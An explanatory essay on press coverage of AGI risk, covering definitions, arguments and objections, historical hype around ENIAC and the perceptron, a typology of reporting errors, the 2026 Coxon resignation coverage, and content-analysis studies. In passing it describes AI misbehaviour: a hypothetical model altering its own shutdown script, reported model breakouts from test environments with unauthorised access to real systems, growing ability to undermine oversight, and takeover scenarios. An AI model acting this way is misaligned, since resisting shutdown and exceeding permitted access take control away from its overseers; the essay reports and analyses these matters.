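# Press coverage of the risk from artificial general intelligence: recurring errors, their effects and attempts to correct them

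## What AGI risk is and how the press came to cover it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Some researchers, including some who are trying to build it, think it could cause a catastrophe as large as human extinction. Others think the idea has no scientific basis. Most people learn of the claim from the news rather than from the papers in which the two camps argue, and researchers in both camps complain that the coverage is inaccurate.

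### Definitions

A narrow AI is a system built for one or a few tasks, such as playing Go. A superintelligence would be far more capable than people in nearly every field. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. AGI risk is the possibility that AGI or superintelligence causes a catastrophe because people misuse it or lose control of it.

Researchers disagree about how to classify current language models. A box in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) sorts AI into the same three levels and reports that most experts still count ChatGPT as narrow, though some disagree. A chatbot that writes code, drafts letters and solves mathematics problems fits poorly in a category meant for Go programs. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" scheme puts the leading language models at its first level, "Emerging AGI", according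 to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence, avoids the dispute by using the term "general-purpose AI" instead.

AGI has no agreed meaning either. Surveys of experts commonly ask about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that could do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) traces the term to a paper by Müller and Bostrom. Other researchers score systems on ten cognitive domains taken from the psychology of human intelligence. On that measure, ChatGPT does well at reading, writing and mathematics but badly at storing long-term memories. In 2023 a research team reported seeing "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. Critics largely accepted the team's account of what the model did but disputed whether it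 was general intelligence. Two forecasters who define AGI differently can therefore give dates ten years apart while expecting much the same events, and a news story that leaves out their definitions will make them seem to disagree about the future.

### The argument for concern and the objections

Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, and training can leave a system with a goal other than the one they intended. Researchers call this failure misalignment. If such a system can also make plans and act on them, money, computing power and staying switched on would help it achieve almost any goal. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) summarises this idea, the instrumental convergence thesis, as saying that AIs are likely to adopt subgoals such as acquiring resources and preserving themselves because those subgoals are so useful.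 If the system is much more capable than the people who try to correct it, they may fail. The philosopher Nick Bostrom concluded in 2014 that existential catastrophe was "a plausible default outcome" of creating superintelligence. The argument doesn't require the system to be malicious or conscious, just as a chess program needs to be neither to take its opponent's queen. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose work appears in the review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), concentrates on systems with advanced capabilities, the ability to plan, and "strategic awareness", by which he means a good enough model of the world to work out what power would make possible, not an inner life.

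Critics dispute several steps of this argument. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) examines the leading informal and mathematical defences of the instrumental convergence thesis and argues that none establishes a version strong enough to support the conclusion. Extra resources would help with many goals, but this does not show that a system would overpower humanity to get them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concedes that nobody yet has a satisfactory general proof. It also sets out two further premises that the argument needs, either of which a reader could doubt while accepting that power is useful: that developers will struggle to remove a tendency to seek power before they release a system, and that superhuman systems with that tendency could do catastrophic harm.

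Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, object on other grounds. They read 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found bold claims with little support, speculative calculations of tipping points, and little about the companies, infrastructure and politics that would have to produce any dangerous system. They also think such speculation hinders regulation of the harms AI does now. This is one form of the distraction hypothesis, the claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Their sample is partial, because they searched two academic databases in September 2024, while much of the debate, as they note, takes place in blogs, books and commentaries. A considerable share of the papers tied the loss of control to machines becoming conscious, sentient or self-aware, which the argument above does not require. A reporter who writes that the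 danger begins when AI "wakes up" may therefore be repeating a claim from a peer-reviewed journal.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that expert opinion on the likelihood of losing control of AI varies greatly, and attributes this to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and how people will deploy them. It also notes that since January 2025 models have shown more advanced planning and more ability to undermine oversight. These findings bear on what future systems will be able to do, but leave plenty of room to disagree about how they will behave and how people will deploy them.

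### From the electronic brain to the extinction statement

Newspapers were writing about machines that think before anyone had coined the term "artificial intelligence". In February 1946 the US War Department and the University of Pennsylvania unveiled ENIAC, an electronic calculator, at a press conference in Philadelphia. It computed the path of an artillery shell in 20 seconds, a job that took a person with a desk calculator three days. Martin (1995) gathered 43 newspaper articles about the machine and sorted the nouns, adjectives and verbs in their headlines. Reporters called it a brain, a robot, a wizard and a "mathematical Frankenstein". The Philadelphia Evening Bulletin ran the headline "30-Ton Electronic Brain at U. of P. Thinks Faster than Einstein". The New York Times was more restrained, with "Electronic Computer Flashes Answers, May Speed Engineering".

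The War Department cautioned from the first day that ENIAC did not replace creative human thinking. The New York Journal-American printed the caution, but under a headline about an "Army 'Robot Brain'". John Mauchly, one of ENIAC's inventors, told the Baltimore Sun much the same thing as the War Department. That autumn the British physicist D. R. Hartree described ENIAC soberly in the journal Nature. The London Times followed up with an article headed "An Electronic Brain", and Hartree wrote to the paper to complain. It published his letter under a heading that called the phrase misleading, but the British press kept using it.

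Martin believes that headlines like these shaped the public's idea of computers for decades. Surveys between 1963 and 1991 found that a significant number of people thought of computers as awesome thinking machines. But the earliest of those surveys came 17 years after the press conference, and Martin analysed only headlines, from clippings among the papers of two computer pioneers. She had no evidence about the people who read them, so the link is a reasonable inference. The fear that went with the metaphor also differed from today's. A Penn State account of research by a scholar named Yood describes office workers anxious about their jobs, and a business-machine industry that had to run a public relations campaign, including testimony before Congress, to calm them.

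Excitement about early learning machines came from scientists and their backers as well as from reporters. In July 1958 the New York Times reported that the US Navy expected the perceptron, a learning machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed with Navy money, to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. A few days later the paper ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", which Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* recalled in the summer of 2026. The machine Rosenblatt built was a room-sized grid of 400 light sensors that sorted images. Researchers trained it by flicking a switch marked "wrong" or "right", and in footage from the mid-1960s it classifies George Harrison of the Beatles as a woman because of his hair.

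The large claims about the perceptron came from Rosenblatt and the Navy, although Rosenblatt blamed the newspapers. In the preface to *Principles of Neurodynamics*, Rosenblatt (1962) likened the popular press to "a pack of happy bloodhounds" and quoted a headline from Tulsa, Oklahoma, "Frankenstein Monster Designed by Navy Robot That Thinks". His complaint about that headline was fair, but in the summer of the announcement Rosenblatt (1958) had himself promised, in his laboratory's magazine, a machine able to perceive and identify its surroundings "without any human training or control". The Navy's *Digital Computer Newsletter* (1958) carried nearly the same words and described the concept as "successfully demonstrated and proven". At the time, the perceptron ran only as a simulation on an IBM computer, and the purpose-built machine was a year from completion.

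The results further down in Rosenblatt's article are much more modest. After training on 100 squares and 100 circles, a small perceptron should correctly name a shape it had already seen with a probability of 0.92, and a new one with a probability of 0.85. The simple version, with no experimenter to guide it, drifted towards giving the same response to everything. A reporter who copied the opening paragraph accurately would still have misinformed readers.

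Magazines for scientists, engineers and technologists shared this habit with daily newspapers. Natale and Ballatore's *Imagining the thinking machine* follows the myth of the thinking machine through two of them, Scientific American and New Scientist, from the 1950s to the early 1970s. The linguist Emily Bender, a critic of the whole field, says in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that "artificial intelligence" was a marketing term from its first use, in a funding proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College.

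In 2014 two famous men from outside AI research brought human extinction into press coverage of AI. The entrepreneur Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" and compared building it to summoning a demon. The physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". A later book review in the Australian magazine Inside Story overstated Hawking's claim, saying he had predicted that AI would eventually end the human race. The book's author, the computer scientist Erik Larson, had argued in the Atlantic in 2015 that the alarm was overblown and might do harm. *Artificial Intelligence: Think Again*, a viewpoint article in Communications of the ACM, dismissed the idea of machines that escape control and kill everyone as a misguided perception, "not widely shared by AI researchers".

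In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that also publishes a list of myths about AI, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The signatories asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". In May the Center for AI Safety, in San Francisco, published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Those who signed one or both texts included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most prominent scientists, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The signatures show that some leading AI researchers took the risk seriously, though not how common that view was. Bareis and colleagues recount that by September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was repeating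 the warning to the European Parliament. Coverage surged again in 2026, especially with the warnings from the AI companies that September.

### What counts as an error

Complaints about coverage tend to combine very different kinds of faults, and a hypothetical example helps to distinguish them. Suppose a researcher tests a language model in a simulated company network. She instructs it to finish a task no matter what, and in 7 of 100 runs it alters the script for shutting it down. She writes that future systems might do the same outside a test.

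(a) A report can misstate its source. "AI will refuse to be switched off, scientist warns" does this, because she wrote "might".

(b) A report can misstate what a system is or did. One newspaper writes that the model broke out onto the internet because it feared for its life, but nothing left the simulation, and the test did not measure fear.

(c) A report can mislead through its picture, its headline or an omission even if every sentence in it is true. Another newspaper correctly reports the figure of 7 runs out of 100, but leaves out the instruction to finish at any cost and prints the story beneath a picture of a metal skeleton with red eyes.

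(d) A report can take a side on a question that experts dispute. For example, two columnists might both describe the test accurately, but one concludes that AGI is too dangerous to build and the other that the danger is a fantasy.

Misstating a source and misstating a system are errors that anyone with the paper can demonstrate. Misleading presentation is a matter of degree, because every report leaves something out. The test is whether an ordinary reader would come away with a false belief about something important to the story. The Journal-American's "Robot Brain" headline, which ran above text that included the War Department's caution, is an example of misleading presentation. Columnists who take a side are not making an error, even if events later prove them wrong.

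The perceptron is the reason for keeping (a) and (b) separate. A journalist can quote a source accurately and still pass on a false claim about a machine, in which case much of the blame lies with the source. The journalist is more to blame if the story states the claim as fact instead of attributing it, or if it omits information readers would need to doubt the claim, such as the fact that the machine does not exist yet.

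Some claims about AI systems, such as that a model "understands" a text or already counts as AGI, cannot be checked against an agreed answer because researchers dispute the definitions. In 2023, for example, they disagreed over whether GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI. A journalist who takes a side on such a question is making a judgement of the kind in (d), and calling that judgement a factual error would also be taking a side.

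## How a warning becomes a news story

Several people handle a warning about AI before a reader sees it. A researcher writes a paper, a letter or a post, and someone announces it. A reporter decides whom to ask about it, an editor adds a headline and a picture, and other outlets copy the story. The claim can change at each stage, and the person who changed it is often not the one named in the byline.

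### From the source to the copies

In the imaginary test described earlier, a language model told to finish its task no matter what alters its shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs. The researcher's paper includes both the instruction and the result, but the abstract may include only the result, with the instruction several pages later. She may also add a guess about future systems that her test does not support. Rosenblatt's article on the perceptron followed this pattern.

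A press release or a post on X has room for about one finding, so a result seen in 7 runs out of 100 easily becomes "an AI model rewrote its own shutdown script". A reporter in a hurry may read nothing else. The reporter then has to choose whom to quote. An engineer from the company that made the model would give readers a different impression of those 7 runs than a critic of the field would, even if the story quoted each of them correctly.

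At many outlets an editor writes the headline and someone else finds the picture. Both work from the finished story and may never see the research paper. A headline has room for perhaps eight words, and "might" is easy to cut. Other outlets then rewrite the story, sometimes in another language. They repeat its mistakes and may never see a later correction to the original.

Haste makes each of these losses more likely. In Straight Arrow News' *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*, Marisa Porto, who teaches journalism at the University of North Carolina, complains that companies release products constantly and that a story can suffer from being even a day late. She adds that few reporters go back to ask whether a product worked. Charlie Warzel, a technology writer at the Atlantic, says journalists rush to cover whatever is filling their own social media feeds.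 Neither measured this, but both know newsrooms well, and the incentive they describe favours whoever writes the first account of an announcement over whoever checks it a month later.

### Whom reporters quote

Brennen, Howard and Nielsen counted the sources in British coverage of AI in 2018, for the Reuters Institute in Oxford. Nielsen reports in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that nearly 60% of the articles were about an industry product, initiative or announcement. People from industry made up 33% of the distinct sources, almost twice the share from universities. A Canadian team found much the same pattern in Canada, where outlets covered AI more as business than as science and quoted very few critics.

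These figures predate ChatGPT and cover AI stories of every kind, so they don't show whom reporters quote about extinction. But if company announcements set the agenda, a warning about extinction is probably most likely to make the news when it comes from a company or from someone quitting one. The British team also thought the coverage encouraged readers to expect a "pseudo-artificial general intelligence", a collection of technologies able to solve nearly any problem. Readers who already believe that machines can do almost anything have less reason to doubt a story in which machines do something terrible.

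An industry source can exaggerate either the promise of AI or its danger. Felix Simon, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Straight Arrow News that reporters tend to accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny. He was talking about claims for what the products can do, but developers' forecasts of catastrophe need the same scrutiny and are harder to check.

### The open letter of January 2015

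In early January 2015, the Future of Life Institute brought about 70 researchers to Puerto Rico for a three-day meeting on AI safety. It invited no reporters so that people would speak candidly. It then published an open letter called "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" and a longer document about the research it wanted done.

Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) compared the letter with the headlines that followed. The signatories wrote of "maximizing the societal benefit of AI" and used hardly any language darker than "potential pitfalls". CNET's headline presented it as a letter to protect humanity from machines, and the BBC's presented it as a pledge to rein in AI research.

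The BBC headline misstated its source, which proposed a list of research topics and did not promise to hold research back. CNET's headline is harder to judge, since the longer document did have a section on superintelligence and some of the people behind it were worried about the subject. But the headline overemphasized that concern, and someone who saw only the headline would think the letter was mainly about dangerous machines.

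A telephone call might have prevented both. Neither story quoted anyone who had worked on the letter or the research document, whereas Popular Science spoke to two people involved in the project. Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell who contributed to both texts, wanted to calm the alarm in the press and to raise nearer problems, such as software that pursues a goal in a way its makers did not foresee. He said superintelligence was "not that big of a worry for us". Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the institute's founders, was alarmed that reporters had written about almost nothing but superintelligence.

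Popular Science complained that reporters reused old quotations from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, neither of whom was an AI researcher. Such quotations are easy to obtain, and readers know the names. The objection is partly fair, but a famous outsider can repeat a serious argument, and Bostrom had made this one in a book a few months earlier. A reporter who reuses a quotation can't ask the speaker a follow-up question, so readers learn that Hawking was worried but not why, or which step of the argument other scientists reject.

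The magazine's own article had some of the faults it complained of. The magazine accused journalists of lying, though the two headlines are better evidence of haste. It also said that the researchers who worried about superintelligence were an "extreme minority", but cited no survey. After Musk announced that he was giving $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, through grants administered by the institute, the magazine had to add a note admitting that it had underplayed the institute's interest in the subject. Selman had described the letter's purpose as he saw it, but an open letter attracts signatures partly by being vague enough for people with different worries to sign. A reporter who asks only one contributor what the letter means may therefore miss how others understood it.

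### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The source of the September 2026 story was a thread on X by Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which developers feed a model huge quantities of text, images and code, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. The Tribune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reprinted the thread at length. Coxon accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He claimed that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade.

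In less quotable parts of the thread, Coxon was optimistic about agreements between American labs and thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models. He also wrote that many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", which fits poorly with his claim about what the people building AI believe. That claim is a secondhand account of his colleagues' beliefs, without evidence that they are correct, so a careful report would attribute the claim to Coxon and the beliefs to his colleagues.

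The press was involved from the first day. Amrith Ramkumar of the Wall Street Journal interviewed Coxon on the Tuesday and explained the story on Wednesday evening in PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026). Asked why this warning had drawn attention when there were so many, he pointed out that Coxon was leaving the industry altogether, that the claims were severe, and that AI systems had recently hacked several organisations. Colleagues had also backed Coxon rather than distancing themselves.

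According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, Coxon decided to leave on his own, then asked friends and members of the AI safety community for advice, and they quickly amplified what he said. Some of them worked at nonprofits whose funders have links to effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good. Critics allege a coordinated plot to win rules that would favour the biggest companies. Taking advice on publicity is weak evidence of a plot, but readers should know about it, just as they should know when a press office arranged an interview.

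Well-known people from outside AI then shared the thread. TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka şirketi Anthropic araştırmacısı Coxon'un istifası yankı uyandırdı* (2026) listed several, including the investor Bill Ackman and the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang. PBS reported 70 million views for Coxon's post on the Wednesday, and Axios reported more than 115 million that night. A copy of the post in Osterhout's *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (2026) showed 169 million about a week after the resignation. An Associated Press report, carried by MPR News as *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), said the posts had reached more than 100 million people, although X counts views, and one person can account for many of them.

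Some outlets softened the thread's central claim when they retold it, and others distorted it. The Associated Press changed "kill us all" to "threaten human life" and attributed the belief to "some" of the people working on AI, a limit Coxon had not set. TRT Haber, the Turkish state broadcaster's news channel, changed the end of the decade to "within 10 years", which more than doubles the time allowed. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* translated the whole thread accurately enough, but its headline called it a "blood-curdling AI confession" and used the phrase "it is believed" for the claim that AI could kill everyone, leaving out who believes it. The Croatian article *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*, published by Dalmacija Danas, took its text from another outlet, 24 sata. In English its headline ends "They believe they can kill us all by 2030", which reads as if the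 engineers would do the killing, although the body of the article words the claim correctly.

Repeating an estimate can also change its source or meaning, even when no one acts in bad faith. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a reply to Coxon on X from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on preventing misalignment. Hubinger wrote that "we" at Anthropic earnestly believe AI could kill all humans, but switched to "I personally" when he put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. On PBS, Ramkumar gave the figure as what "we" think, which made it a company view, and a few minutes later the presenter, Geoff Bennett, attributed roughly 10% to Coxon. *Meet Jacob Coxon* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) correctly attributed the estimate to Hubinger but said it applied in the absence of stronger regulation or a coordinated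 slowdown, a condition that does not appear in his quoted post.

The Axios headline conflicted with the interview. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported Coxon's admission that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he feared that the pressure to race would lead to it. The headline called him a whistleblower, a label he rejects because he revealed no company secrets. The illustration, credited to Aïda Amer, showed a giant cursor piercing the Earth, which bled blue. The article's last line described people who had seen AI's peak capabilities and were warning that "what they saw" could end humanity. Coxon had written about systems that would exist "soon", so the line presented a forecast as a description of existing systems. The Associated Press illustrated its report with a plain photograph of Anthropic's website on a computer screen, which was not misleading.

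### The question about how it would happen

Television and podcast interviewers asked Coxon how AI would kill everyone, and he did not have a good answer. The media scholar Ethan Zuckerman quotes his exchange with Natalie Kitroeff on The Daily, the New York Times podcast. "Yeah, the concrete scenario is actually a tough question", Coxon began. He then imagined a future version of Claude, Anthropic's model, hacking into a military drone and using it to kill people. Zuckerman objects that someone in the US government would first have to make armed drones accessible over the public internet. Even then, one drone would not be nearly enough to cause extinction.

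Hubinger did little better elsewhere. He told CBS News, "It will be smart enough to kill us", according to The Free Press Journal. On CNN he pointed to the recent hack by an OpenAI model. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) thinks the interviewer should have asked whether he had any other evidence, and notes that nobody seemed curious how he arrived at his number.

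On the BBC's Newsnight, Geoffrey Hinton agreed with the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, that 10% was not an unreasonable estimate of the risk. She replied "Wow… oh my God" and asked how it could happen, according to The Poke's *Victoria Derbyshire's eye-opening response to the threat posed by AI to humanity* (2026). Hinton said a much smarter system would have so many ways of doing it that speculating was not worthwhile. When she pressed him for one example, he offered engineered viruses and devastating cyberattacks. Asking for an example was good journalism, but people shared her reaction instead, and The Poke, a humour site, built its article around it.

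Hinton has some reason to be reluctant, because the argument for AGI risk does not depend on any particular method, and someone facing a far more capable opponent can expect to lose without knowing how. But this answer only works for a listener who already accepts that such a system will exist and will want people out of the way, and experts disagree on those points. An interviewer who asks how AI would kill people will get either no real answer or a scenario that sounds like a film. It would be more useful to ask why developers would fail to notice the problem before release, or what the guest would expect to see by next year if the forecast were right.

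Bennett came closer to this on PBS. He suggested to Ramkumar that the worry was about a chain of events involving a much more capable future system, not a chatbot out to kill people. Ramkumar, a reporter who had covered the subject, then described a chain in which models train their successors, learn to reject commands, gain control of drones or robots, and decide that they can meet their objectives without humans. He added that the people who worry about this do not necessarily consider it likely. His explanation gave viewers more of the argument than the quoted answers of the man who had resigned over the issue.

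### Complaints about the September coverage

In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026), the technology writer Karl Bode accuses the press of sensationalism, claiming that reporters spent weeks telling people that software had become as aware as a human being and was about to wipe everyone out. This poorly describes the reports from the Associated Press, PBS and Axios, none of which claims that any system is conscious. Bode also attributes to Coxon the belief that software has "gone sentient", which appears nowhere in the thread. His objection to outlets that treated the resignation as whistleblowing is better founded, since Coxon had disclosed very little that was new.

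Other critics were careless too. The political scientist Ian Bremmer, whose reply Osterhout reproduces, was surprised that Coxon could be so definite "after six weeks on the job". Coxon had spent four months at Anthropic, after a longer period at OpenAI. Zuckerman mistakenly names OpenAI, instead of Anthropic, as the company Coxon was leaving.

Reporters also had real events to cover. The Associated Press recalled that OpenAI and Anthropic had announced that summer, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Coxon cited the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as a warning shot. A resignation over safety at one of those companies was newsworthy. But the incidents do not show that AI will cause human extinction, and a report that moves from the incidents to extinction without explaining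 the steps between them misleads its readers, even if each sentence is true.

Another group of critics thinks the coverage amounted to free marketing. Coxon had insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, replies that a warning can be both alarmist and an advertisement, "intentional or not". OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may well pay more for a technology powerful enough to end civilisation. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) also finds a precedent in the pause letter of March 2023, which was followed by hundreds of billions of dollars of investment.

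Jeff Jarvis, a veteran critic of the news business, charges that the media "lap up the AI overlords' claims" and treat the heads of AI companies "as experts and even intellectuals" (quoted in Downes, 2026, *They're Covering the Wrong AI Story*). He would rather see reporters investigate those executives' philosophies. Downes found Jarvis's article overstated and crude, "but it's not wrong". David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, suspects that companies such as Anthropic talk of doom to raise money and to obtain regulation that suits them, as Ramkumar explained on PBS.

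The usual reply is that these people mean what they say. Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He told Mills that he still holds equity in OpenAI, but he was willing to consider a temporary ban on improving models, which would be unlikely to raise the value of that equity. Ball, who strongly dislikes the coverage, thinks both Coxon and Hubinger acted in good faith. In *'Machine Gods' explores the latest developments in the world of AI* (Inskeep, 2026), the technology journalist Kevin Roose says that the people building AI are "in some sense the most scared of it", and that Facebook's staff never talked about their product like that.

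This answers Sacks better than it answers Serazio, whose argument doesn't depend on anyone being insincere. It does depend on talk of doom helping to sell AI, and his commentary gives no evidence of that. He describes AI as deeply unpopular, and the themes he found in more than seventy AI commercials included empowerment and efficiency. Sincerity is also a limited defence, because a forecast is no more likely to come true when the person quoted believes it. Roose's observation may also partly reflect who applies for the jobs. Coxon moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, and a company with that reputation will attract people who were already worried. Many people in the industry disagree with them, including Jensen Huang, who has a commercial interest in AI as head of the chipmaker Nvidia. He admired Coxon's courage but condemned predictions of armageddon as irresponsible.

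Complaints about marketing and distraction mostly concern which stories editors run and whose opinions they treat as authoritative. Ball would like the attention to go to fraud, AI-generated child abuse images, breaches of copyright and political deepfakes, and he cites the science policy scholar Jack Stilgoe's worry that talk of existential threats creates a smokescreen for such harms. Zuckerman takes up a suggestion from the AI critic Gary Marcus that people should spend less time estimating the probability of doom and more estimating the probability of dystopia, especially government surveillance. An editor can share these priorities and still find no errors in the extinction stories. Researchers can test whether such stories reduce readers' concern about present harms.

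*Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* (Linehan, 2026), in the Irish Times, faulted the coverage for leaving readers "uncomfortably short on answers". Some journalists did try to help, including Stern (2026), whose *A guide to AI killing us all* offered a "Normal Person's Guide" to the scenarios three days after the resignation. But a reader who knows that Coxon is sincere, that Hubinger says 10% and that Huang disagrees still has no way to choose between them. A report that doesn't help readers choose is inaccurate only if the omission leads them to believe something false, for instance that Hubinger calculated his 10% from data.

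One of Coxon's claims at least has a date. Reporter.gr's Greek version of his Wall Street Journal interview, *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, reports him as saying that things could already be out of control by the end of next year. Because he said "could", he would not necessarily be wrong if that didn't happen. Still, a reporter could ask him now what he would count as out of control, and call him in December 2027 to ask whether it has happened.

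## How alarmed the coverage is when articles are counted

Critics of the coverage usually argue from examples. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* cites a June 2023 TIME cover, "THE END OF HUMANITY", and a headline about evil robots rising up like the Terminator. A critic arguing that the press adores AI could probably find just as many headlines about tutoring software and cancer scans. Nielsen's complaint is almost the opposite of Freethink's: reporters too often take the industry's claims at face value. Both complaints can be true of different articles, and finding out which kind is more common requires counting the articles in a sample.

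### How a content analysis works

Researchers choose the outlets, the period and the search terms, collect the articles that match, and write rules for sorting them. *Population health AI researchers' perceptions of the public portrayal of AI*, for example, counted an article as positive if it described benefits and left out possible harms or mentioned them only briefly, negative if it did the reverse, and balanced if it gave both equal space or took no clear position. Usually two or more people apply the rules to the same articles separately, and the researchers check how often they agree. If there are too many articles to read, people sort a few hundred by hand and a program sorts the rest.

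To test the program, researchers compare its labels with the hand-coded ones. Precision is the share of articles it labels "negative" that really are negative. Recall is the share of negative articles that it labels "negative". The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and a perfect program scores 1.

The rule for accepting a label can change the result a great deal. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Fast and Horvitz paid three people to label each paragraph in their sample, then checked one label, military uses of AI, themselves. When they accepted the label if at least one person had chosen it, 81% of the labelled paragraphs were correct. When they required two people, all were correct, but they missed 41% of the real cases. For every 100 real mentions, they would count about 123 under the lenient rule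 and 59 under the strict one. They used the lenient rule, so their counts of particular fears are probably somewhat too high.

The counts also depend on the search terms. A search for "robot" also returns articles about vacuum cleaners and space probes, and a search for "AI" returns articles about tumour scanners as well as superintelligence. *AI in the German Media* criticises research on AI hype for treating "AI" as a single, stable thing when newspapers portray it in different ways.

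The choice of outlets and subjects can also affect how alarmed the coverage appears. *Quality of science journalism in the age of Artificial Intelligence explored with a mixed methodology* examined 40 science-news articles from several countries and found that 34 were mainly positive or neutral and 5 had a pessimistic tone. *Reporting of screening and diagnostic AI rarely acknowledges ethical, legal, and social implications* found that stories about AI in medical diagnosis were far more positive than stories about AI in general. Neither result is much evidence of how alarmed tabloid front pages are.

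The simplest sentiment programs add up words from a list. Such a program would probably mark "the hospital's AI cut the risk of death" as bad news because of "risk" and "death", and might mark "superintelligence wins a brilliant victory over humanity" as good news. A few words can distort the results from even a very large sample. In *Bad News or Mad News*, which covers about 55,000 front-page stories, negativity was associated more with anger than with fear, apparently because the lists of angry words included a few foreign policy terms. Fast and Horvitz avoided this problem by asking people whether a paragraph implied optimism or pessimism about the future of AI.

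Changes in the tone of AI coverage also need to be compared with changes in the news as a whole. Rozado's *The Increasing Negativity and Emotionality of News Media Headlines* reports that 23 million headlines from 47 American outlets grew more negative between 2000 and 2019, whatever their subject. AI stories could have become gloomier over those years only because the rest of the news did.

Tone is also a poor guide to accuracy. In 1958, newspapers reported that the perceptron would lead to a machine that could walk, talk and reproduce itself. Those stories would have counted as very optimistic, but the predictions in them were wrong.

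### Counts from before ChatGPT

Fast and Horvitz searched more than 3 million New York Times articles published from January 1986 to mid-2016, and found over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". After they removed the irrelevant ones, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period. The people who labelled the coverage as optimistic or pessimistic agreed only 70% of the time, but their disagreement alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

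The share of AI articles that mentioned a fear of losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and recent years. But the sample contained only 231 such mentions in thirty years, fewer than eight a year on average, so a handful of articles could change the trend. The researchers defined the category using film scenarios such as Skynet, but many of the mentions may have been milder. One of their examples, from 2009, describes computer scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control over systems that do everything from waging war to answering customers' phone calls. The researchers had a separate category for a "singularity" in which machines replace or kill people.

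To see whether the trend went beyond one newspaper, they trained a program on their labels and ran it on Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015. Mentions of losing control rose there as well. This makes it less likely that the trend was peculiar to the Times, though Reddit users also read newspapers, so their posts may reflect press coverage.

Garvey and Maskal (2020), in *Sentiment Analysis of the News Media on Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether news coverage of AI is negative. Some people in AI blame public worry on hostile coverage, and on pictures from the Terminator films in particular, a belief the two researchers connect with what they call the "Terminator Syndrome". They ran news from 1956 to 2018 through Google's commercial sentiment tool and found no support for the claim that coverage was negative, though this does not show that it was positive. The tool reads only text, so its scores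 cannot settle the complaint about pictures, and users cannot easily see why it gives an article a particular score.

The German press wrote more about AI in business than about doomsday. Kieslich, Došenović and Marcinkowski (2022), in *Everything, but hardly any science fiction*, analysed 4,968 articles from 2018 to 2021 that mentioned AI in the title or introduction. They used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, and named the groups themselves. Seven of the 25 topics were economic, and together they made up about 32% of the coverage. "AI in Fiction", which covered subjects such as novels and films, made up 4.2%, and "Future AI", which included both dystopias and utopias, made up 2.7%.

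These percentages describe what the articles were about rather than how worried they sounded. A business story can contain a frightening paragraph about superintelligence, and a film review can make fun of the idea. Still, if the German press had been preoccupied with machine uprisings, "Future AI" would probably not have ranked as low as twentieth out of 25.

Newspapers could also be negative about AI for reasons unrelated to extinction. *Partisan Media Sentiment Toward Artificial Intelligence* analysed 7,840 American articles and found that liberal-leaning outlets were more averse to AI than conservative-leaning ones. The difference came largely from concern that AI would magnify social biases, and coverage grew more negative after the killing of George Floyd. The articles date from May 2019 to May 2021, according to Virginia Tech's *How certain media talk about AI may have everything to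 do with political ideology* (2023). The tone of these outlets is therefore a poor measure of alarm about AGI, because it reflected a debate about race and discrimination.

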